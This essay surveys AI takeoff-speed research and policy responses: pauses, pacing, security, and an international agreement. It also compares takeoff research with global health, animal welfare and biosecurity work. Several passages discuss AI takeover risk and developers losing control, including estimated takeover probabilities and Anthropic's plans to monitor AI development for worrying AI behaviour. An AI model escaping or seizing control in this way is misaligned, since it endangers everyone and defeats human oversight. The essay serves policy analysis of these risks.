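METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Cotra read METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

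It makes sense to count expected progress because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of its filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But the company hasn't published the forecasts it relied on, so outsiders can't check its decision.

Meeting the threshold mainly triggers closer oversight. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AIs. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. None of these measures would pause development. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

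The company has since slowed down a little on its own. It delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60–90 days at first.

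Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland also estimates that a 14-day wait before each new model joins the research, applied throughout takeoff, would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60–90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively. These repeated waits slow the feedback loop itself, so even short ones can achieve more than a longer delay to a single training run.

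### Pausing before the explosion

Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the main case for a slow takeoff, now wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress. He was speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November interview that took place shortly after he joined OpenAI's board. He thinks that if AI development doesn't slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

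He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that one arriving within the year would have a more than 30% chance of doing so.

Christiano expects developers to lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, so he thinks they will probably need to slow down. But their security is too weak to do this safely. If a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone would have a good chance of stealing it or the methods for building it. China could then continue, and the company would be under pressure to continue too, even if its own models were going wrong. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

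The need for better security is the best argument against saving delay for later, because without it companies may have no delay left to use. This argument depends a good deal on takeoff being fast. In a takeoff lasting five years, companies could improve their security while continuing to develop AI, but in one lasting a few months they would have to finish most of that work beforehand. The argument also gets weaker the longer it takes to secure a company against a determined government. If it took six months, the chips available for the largest training run would roughly double at past rates, so the overhang would be small. A pause of several years would be much riskier unless it also limited chips.

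The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In August, some of its members thought aggressive pacing would already be clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. After bringing their forecasts forward in November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would, under his plan, resume as slowly as they could without losing.

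In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he also thinks companies must slow down, and he wrote two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that progress would still seem fast if they did.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. The AI Futures Project illustrates the difference with a hypothetical full-speed takeoff that has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, slowing down in the United States alone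 might reduce the chance to about 40% without letting China get ahead.

### *AI 2040* and an international agreement

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends an agreement called Plan A, and stresses that this is not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year (*First look*, 2026).

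Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other will cut corners. All AI research would become public, so dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, write that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. About 99% of the chips that matter for AI are in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

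An agreement this long would leave the world with many chips that companies weren't using to advance AI. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because they could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Its solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its chips.

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic thought that limits on large data centres wouldn't be enough, because researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and Plan A would require them to publish it. Kokotajlo's side replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant preferred to allow better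 algorithms but restrict the supply of chips, which might gain 15–30 years. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, restricting chips has the advantage of leaving much less hardware for it to use.

A more immediate problem is that the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the agreement in their scenario. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026), whose median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028, says that a pause or aggressive pacing may have to come within 6–12 months. He therefore recommends persuading companies to act without government, or lobbying California. He would turn to the federal government only after a much more serious AI incident than any so far.

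### The risk of never restarting

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), makes the most direct recent argument that a pause would do too much harm. It argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. Investors are easily frightened, in wolajacy's view, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, with only the slow improvement of chips left to drive progress. wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence ("if no one builds it, everyone dies") would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk.

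The argument depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, that a pause would halve that risk, and that never building it would be as bad as catastrophe. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of never restarting is below about 11%. If the pause instead cut the risk from 50% to 20%, it would be worthwhile if the chance of never restarting were below 37.5%.

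In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks AI development is unlikely to stop for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable. Grace compares worrying about such a long stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

wolajacy's argument also conflicts with the worry about accumulated chips. If a pause caused investment to collapse, companies would stop buying chips and there would be little overhang. If they kept buying, restarting would be easy, though perhaps dangerously fast. Critics of a pause can't assume the worst version of both outcomes. An AI winter is also less likely if companies can keep earning money from the models they already have, as they could under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, which would devote all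 their computing power to outside customers during a pause. Their share prices might still fall, since investors are paying for growth.

The argument against stopping now is strongest if takeoff is slow or never happens. If progress depends on rising investment, AI is unlikely to escape its developers' control within a year, so stopping now would achieve less. But METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, which is hard to explain with chips and investment alone.

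### What depends on speed

| Proposal | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Little or no takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, to avoid accumulating chips | The jump after a delay could be enormous, but hurrying also leaves less time to prepare | Smaller jump, and more time to correct mistakes | Little reason to hurry or to wait |
| Save delay for takeoff | Worth most, but easy to start too late | Workable, since people can see AI changing the world | Nothing to save it for |
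| Pause now to improve security | Strongest case, because there may be no time later | Companies can improve security as they go | Mostly cost |
| Negotiate a long international slowdown | Necessary if alignment takes years, but talks must finish before takeoff | Still useful, with more time to negotiate | Hard to justify |
| Carry on without a pause | Hard to defend unless alignment is easy or a pause would be permanent | More reasonable, if people can slow down later | Best choice |

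Better security is worth having at any takeoff speed, because a developer whose model is stolen loses its lead. Evaluators inside the companies are too, because nobody can enforce a waiting period or an agreement without knowing what the companies are doing. Knowing the takeoff speed would not be enough to work out how hard alignment is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks a good plan must work if the crucial events happen that year and include a fallback if they don't. Trial versions of the slowdown rules come close to meeting this standard. In August, the AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to slow AI sharply, but they all supported starting trials immediately. Their preferred trial would require companies to devote 5–20% of their computing power to safety research and publish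 most of the results.

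## How takeoff researchers differ from those who work on other causes

The takeoff estimates behind these plans come from a few small organisations whose researchers mostly know one another. Some of them get their money from a grantmaker that also funds malaria prevention and campaigns for farmed chickens. But takeoff researchers work with much weaker evidence than most people in those fields, and may learn that they were wrong only when it is too late for that knowledge to help.

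### How the field formed

Much of the early argument about takeoff speeds took place on a blog. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement.

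In November 2006 the institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which later gave rise to LessWrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, and their posts later filled most of a book of more than 700 pages. The two argued again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky and Christiano took up the question in a Discord chat in September 2021.

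Bostrom's *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as a chapter of a book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own. The Future of Humanity Institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its faculty at Oxford stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

By then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also employed researchers, had become a centre for this work. Davidson built his takeoff model there, and Epoch AI wrote its code. Davidson, Cotra and their colleague Joe Carlsmith all left in 2025, the year Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says he is sorry to lose them but glad that organisations such as Forethought and METR can now host such research.

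Four organisations now do much of the research on takeoff speeds. The table draws on Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Epoch AI's *Our funding* and the staff lists of the other two.

| Organisation | Staff | Money | Main work on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About 13 full-time posts in its basic 2026 budget, 16 in a larger one | $4.1 million or $5.1 million for 2026 | Models of a software intelligence explosion |
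| AI Futures Project | 7 | About $4.5 million in new funding by September 2025 | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* and regular forecasts |
| Epoch AI | Growing roughly threefold | About $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 | Data on chips, algorithms and AI abilities |
| METR | At least 25 technical and 7 operations staff | Donations, but none from AI companies | Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research |

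Takeoff researchers try to influence people in different ways. Epoch AI publishes data and does no lobbying. The AI Futures Project reported in 2025 that it had run about 35 tabletop exercises, each about four hours long, in which players act as the American president, China or the head of an AI company. METR is known for finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year, on subjects from coups to the value of the long-term future.

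### A question within AI risk

Effective altruists treat takeoff speed as a research question within AI risk, not as a cause area of its own. It is a bit like insecticide resistance in malaria work. People who fund bednets study how quickly mosquitoes are becoming resistant because they want to prevent malaria.

Someone who forecasts AI timelines might want to know in which year AI will be able to do a fifth of all AI research tasks. A takeoff researcher would want to know how long after that it will take before AI can do the rest. An alignment researcher can test ideas on today's models without knowing either answer. Someone in AI governance works on the rules and institutions that determine who may build or use AI.

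In practice the same people often do several of these jobs. The AI Futures Project uses one model to forecast both timelines and takeoff. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) records a talk Davidson gave at an AI governance institute while his paper was still a draft. Forethought's planned topics for 2026 included AI-enabled coups, deals with AI systems and the governance of space, but not takeoff speed. In October, however, Forethought returned to its estimate of the size of a software intelligence explosion.

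Because the work is so mixed, no budget shows how much money goes to takeoff research, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for three of the four organisations. Forethought's larger budget and the AI Futures Project's new funding add up to just under $10 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces a further $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, or about $23 million a year. The total is about $32 million a year, or 3% of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Only part of this money goes to takeoff research, so takeoff research is probably a very small part of spending on AI risk, even with METR's share included.

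### What effective altruists want to fund, and what they fund

The latest survey of effective altruists with published results is from 2024 and had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen, Moss and Ballan report in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty. Biosecurity followed at 62%. Only the ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the surveys began asking about them.

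Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. The next table compares their answers with rough estimates of where the money went in 2025, from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026).

| Cause | Share respondents wanted | All funders | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 37% | 50% | 35% | 40% |
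| Global catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics | 35% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 24% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | Not asked separately | 5% | Not listed | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The categories don't match exactly. The survey's categories included "near-term" work for people and "longtermist" work, meaning work aimed mainly at the far future, and its averages add up to more than 100%. But the gap for animals, which get less than half the share that respondents wanted, is too large to result from the mismatch in categories. An earlier survey, in *EA Survey cause prioritization*, listed AI risks separately, and respondents gave them 23% on average.

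Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective health programmes, account for about 80% of the money, so a change at either can greatly change the totals. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year because helping to create new organisations takes so much staff time. In August alone, however, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

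Global health hasn't lost its funding as a result. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants for people and farmed animals that year. GiveWell (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has also set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, more than its previous support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that also supports the AI Futures Project, gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists planned 2026 giving of $20–40 million by the fund and $100 million by the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures.

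All these totals are uncertain, partly because funders publish grants late or not at all. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first concluded that total funding had been falling since 2022, but retracted this after readers pointed out funding missing from the data. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's database might omit half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

### What counts as evidence

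Global health has the best evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) describes how GiveWell reviewed a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and found that chlorinating water cuts deaths among children under five by 12%. Open Philanthropy's largest health grant of 2024 went to clean water.

Suppose a district has 100,000 young children and 1% of them die each year. Chlorination would prevent 12% of those 1,000 deaths, or 120. At an invented cost of $5 per child, the programme would cost $500,000, or about $4,200 per death prevented. If only 0.5% of the children died each year, it would cost about $8,300 per death prevented. This is why a grantmaker deciding what to fund needs local death rates as well as the 12% figure, and why Open Philanthropy calls clean water highly cost-effective only "in some locations".

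Farmed animal welfare work relies less on trials. Campaigners persuade companies to promise better conditions, then check whether they follow through. Coefficient Giving cites a report that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, and expects the share to fall as the 2025 deadlines arrive. Each pledge has a deadline and a named company, so people can tell fairly quickly whether it failed. It is harder to know how much better a hen's life is without a cage, or whether the company would have changed anyway.

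Pandemic prevention is more like takeoff research. Coefficient Giving's plan for engineered pandemics has four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, safer buildings, systems that detect unfamiliar germs, and rapid development of medicines. Engineers can test a respirator in a laboratory, but nobody can run a trial of the whole plan. Biosecurity researchers can still learn from ordinary outbreaks. The Sentinel project in West Africa, for example, helped with the responses to COVID-19, mpox and Ebola. Takeoff researchers have no earlier takeoff to study and can only draw loose analogies with events such as the industrial revolution.

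| | Global health | Farmed animals | Pandemic prevention | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people study | Which programmes prevent most death and illness per dollar | Which campaigns improve animals' lives | How to prevent or survive the worst outbreaks | How quickly AI will go from partial to full automation, and beyond |
| Main evidence | Trials and health records | Company reports and studies of animal welfare | Laboratory tests, past outbreaks and models | Models, historical analogies and measurements of AI research |
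| When mistakes show | Months or years | Often when a pledge falls due | Soon for equipment, perhaps never for the whole plan | Within months for short forecasts, otherwise during takeoff or after it |
| Who benefits | Mostly poor families | Mostly chickens and other farmed animals | Potentially everyone | Potentially everyone, but only if somebody makes a better decision |
| Decision it changes | Which programme to fund, and where | Which companies to press | Which defences to build | Which safety projects come first, and when to slow AI down |

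Takeoff research also helps people less directly than work such as water chlorination, which protects children whether or not anyone reads a study about it. A takeoff estimate helps only if a funder, company or government acts on it.

Short-term forecasts let takeoff researchers discover some mistakes early. The AI Futures Project learned within three months that its model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speedup the group now believes in. But a forecaster who predicts next year's benchmarks correctly can still be wrong about takeoff, because people who expect very different takeoffs often predict similar results for the next few months.

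### A bednet trial and a new takeoff estimate

Researchers funded by Coefficient Giving have identified compounds that could be added to bednets to stop malaria parasites developing inside mosquitoes. Imagine that a company makes these nets and a grantmaker currently pays for ordinary ones. An ordinary net costs $5 to deliver, and every 1,000 nets prevent one death, so preventing a death costs $5,000. The new net costs $6.

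The grantmaker can work out before the trial what result would justify switching. The new nets cost 20% more, so they have to prevent over 20% more deaths. If the trial finds that they prevent 40% more, with a plausible range of 25–55%, the cost per death prevented falls to about $4,300, or $4,800 even at the bottom of the range. The grantmaker then switches, and keeps monitoring malaria in case the nets work less well outside the trial.

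Now suppose the median estimate of how long takeoff will last, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all, falls from three years to six months. The grantmaker has to choose between a two-year programme to train safety researchers and a three-month project to write tests for safety research done by AI, both of which would start when takeoff does. The grantmaker thinks the training programme would do twice as much good if both finished before takeoff ended, but that neither would be any use if it finished later.

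Estimating how likely each project is to finish in time requires the whole range of estimates, not just the median. The first column below comes from Davidson's published probabilities, which have a median of three years, with some values interpolated. The second assumes that every possible takeoff is a sixth as long.

| | Median of three years | Median of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the three-month project finishes in time | 90% | 66% |
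| Chance that the two-year programme finishes in time | 59% | 17% |
| Value of the three-month project | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Value of the two-year programme | 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 | 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 |

The training programme is the better choice under the old estimate, but the short project is worth nearly twice as much under the new one. If the grantmaker gives the two estimates equal weight, the programme is worth 0.76 and the short project 0.78. The decision therefore depends on how far to trust the new estimate, and there is no trial to settle that.

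A lower median estimate based on new measurements from several AI companies would deserve more weight than one that came from changing an assumption. Davidson's median fell by more than a year when he lowered his guess of how much computation AGI needs, though he had no new evidence about takeoff itself. In the 2023 summary of his model, Davidson says he "eye-ball adjusted" its results.

Starting the training programme now would be better than choosing between the two projects. If takeoff is more than two years away, the programme will finish before takeoff begins, however fast takeoff is. Expecting a faster takeoff can therefore be a reason to start slow projects sooner, but it is a reason to drop them if takeoff might begin next year. So the grantmaker also needs to forecast when takeoff will begin.

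The closest real case is Coefficient Giving's response to shorter timelines, though it didn't say its view of takeoff speed had changed. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. It has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. But it thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if timelines were long, so it hasn't had to rely entirely on one forecast.

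### Where the methods overlap

Measured and modelled causes overlap somewhat, because health researchers often need models too, especially for treatments that don't exist yet. Open Philanthropy gave the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine $197,429 to model tuberculosis vaccines. Researchers doing this work have to guess how many people would take a vaccine and how long its protection would last, but they can compare their predictions with actual cases once countries begin using it.

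Estimates for farmed animals can also differ widely. The French campaign group L214 estimated that one chicken producer's promise would cover up to 400 million birds a year. Coefficient Giving estimated that this promise and a German supermarket's would together affect about 165 million. A funder who relied on the larger figure would think the campaign more than twice as cost-effective as a funder who relied on the smaller one.

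Takeoff researchers borrow heavily from economics. Davidson's model uses standard tools for studying growth and automation, and he thanks the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec for comments. Other economists, such as Garicano and Imas, have also taken up the question. In its trials of AI coding tools, METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, much as a medical trial assigns patients to a treatment.

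Unlike researchers who work on other causes, takeoff researchers study an event that happens at most once. Vaccine researchers can correct a model that was wrong about one country before they apply it to the next, but takeoff researchers can't use one takeoff to improve their forecast of another. Even a perfect trial of coding tools in 2026 would measure only one early part of a takeoff.

### Can anyone check the models?

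The broadest criticism from outside the movement predates the current models. A writer at Econlib, responding to the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, objected that "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". Davidson admits in his *Takeoff speeds report* that most of the quantities he uses, such as the share of cognitive tasks AI can readily do, aren't straightforward to measure. His forecast is also very wide, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years.

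He replies that people can use a view about takeoff to predict what will happen before AGI. If the predictions turn out right, people should trust the view more, and if not, its holders can change their minds. Researchers have also begun to measure things that earlier writers could only imagine, such as how much AI speeds up research inside a company. These measurements answer part of the criticism, but they still can't show how long the returns to software research will stay high.

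A wide range can still be useful if it rules out a bad plan. By Davidson's estimates, a programme that helps only if takeoff lasts 20 years has about a one-in-ten chance of being useful, which may be reason enough to reject it. But the range helps little with a choice as close as the one in the example.

### A small circle of authors

Davidson thanks Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on AI risk, for many of the model's core ideas. The commenters include Christiano, Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Yudkowsky, all of whom have made their own arguments or forecasts about takeoff. Epoch AI, which built the software, gets most of its listed donations from the grantmaker where Davidson then worked. Shulman has also given Epoch AI $100,000.

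None of this is improper, and it is hard to avoid in a small field. But it means that five similar forecasts may provide much less information than five independent studies. If the forecasters all learned to think about software progress from the same model, averaging their answers won't remove a mistake in that model.

The circle includes people who disagree strongly. Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden takeoff than Davidson does, and Erdil thinks a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, so they have good reason to point out each other's errors. Researchers without ties to the movement could still find more errors than another round of comments from the same people would, particularly if they started from their own data.

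Funding sources matter too. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Epoch AI does paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says it insists on editorial independence and discloses sponsorship. Donors have few places to get a second opinion on AI grants. Moore finds that Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused charity evaluator that covers AI risks or pandemics, though several grantmakers work on them.

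### Who chooses to study takeoff

People who think takeoff will be fast have more reason to study it than people who think it will never happen. This could bias the field even if every member is honest. Suppose the public's estimates of the chance of a fast takeoff are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50%. If only people with estimates above 50% become takeoff researchers, the researchers' average estimate will be 75% before anyone has done any research.

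The survey suggests that something similar may happen in the movement as a whole. Respondents who describe themselves as highly engaged would give longtermist causes a 39% share, compared with 35% for respondents in general. Pedersen and colleagues also find that people who favour deferring to mainstream experts tend to give AI risks lower priority. This fits the idea that people join because they already agree, but they might also become more worried about AI after joining.

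Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, but he changed his mind. Looking back in March, he was struck by "how much more accurate" people with short timelines had been than he was. One person's change of mind doesn't remove the bias, and Berger was writing about the arrival of AGI rather than the speed of takeoff afterwards.

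The best protection is to include sceptics in the field. Thorstad, Whitfill and Wu, and Naam have all published arguments that takeoff researchers now have to answer. But sceptics usually have other things to work on, so someone who concludes that there will be no intelligence explosion may write only one paper about it, while someone who expects one may study it for ten years.

### Present suffering and the value of an answer

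The moral objection is that money spent on takeoff forecasts could instead help people and animals who are suffering now. Forethought and the AI Futures Project might together spend roughly $10 million in a year. If preventing a child's death cost $4,200, an invented figure, that money would save about 2,400 children.

Supporters reply that AI threatens people alive today, so nobody has to value distant generations to care about it. With a world population of about eight billion, $10 million of research would save as many lives on average as the chlorine if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 3.3 million. That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could detect such a small change or even be sure that the research reduced the risk. It might instead increase the risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, worry that talk of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

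Farmed animal advocates have the further complaint that 2025 spending on animals was far below what survey respondents wanted. Takeoff research receives too little money to explain that gap. But if takeoff researchers persuade funders that AI is more urgent than everything else, they could affect animal funding far more than their own budgets suggest. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farmed animals this year.

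Even people who prioritise AI can doubt that takeoff research is worth the effort, because many safety projects make sense at any takeoff speed. The value of the research depends on how likely it is to change what a funder does. Suppose a $10 million research programme might lead a funder with $1 billion to choose grants that do 20% more good. That improvement would be worth $200 million, so the research pays for itself if the chance of it is above 5%. With a budget of $100 million, the chance would have to be above 50%. The case for takeoff research has therefore strengthened as AI safety budgets have grown, provided that funders use the results.

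It isn't clear how often they do. Berger writes that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding it, and that Coefficient Giving increasingly needs researchers who can bridge it. Forethought's *Donate* is more hopeful. It credits early work by Bostrom, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Christiano with starting much of today's effort to reduce AI risk, and says that Forethought's own research has fed into AI companies' plans and changed how 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems.

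These claims come from an appeal for donations, and they are stronger evidence of influence than of benefit, because a wrong estimate can influence a funder as easily as a right one. Still, the early history supports spending some money on questions that look too speculative for ordinary academic funders.
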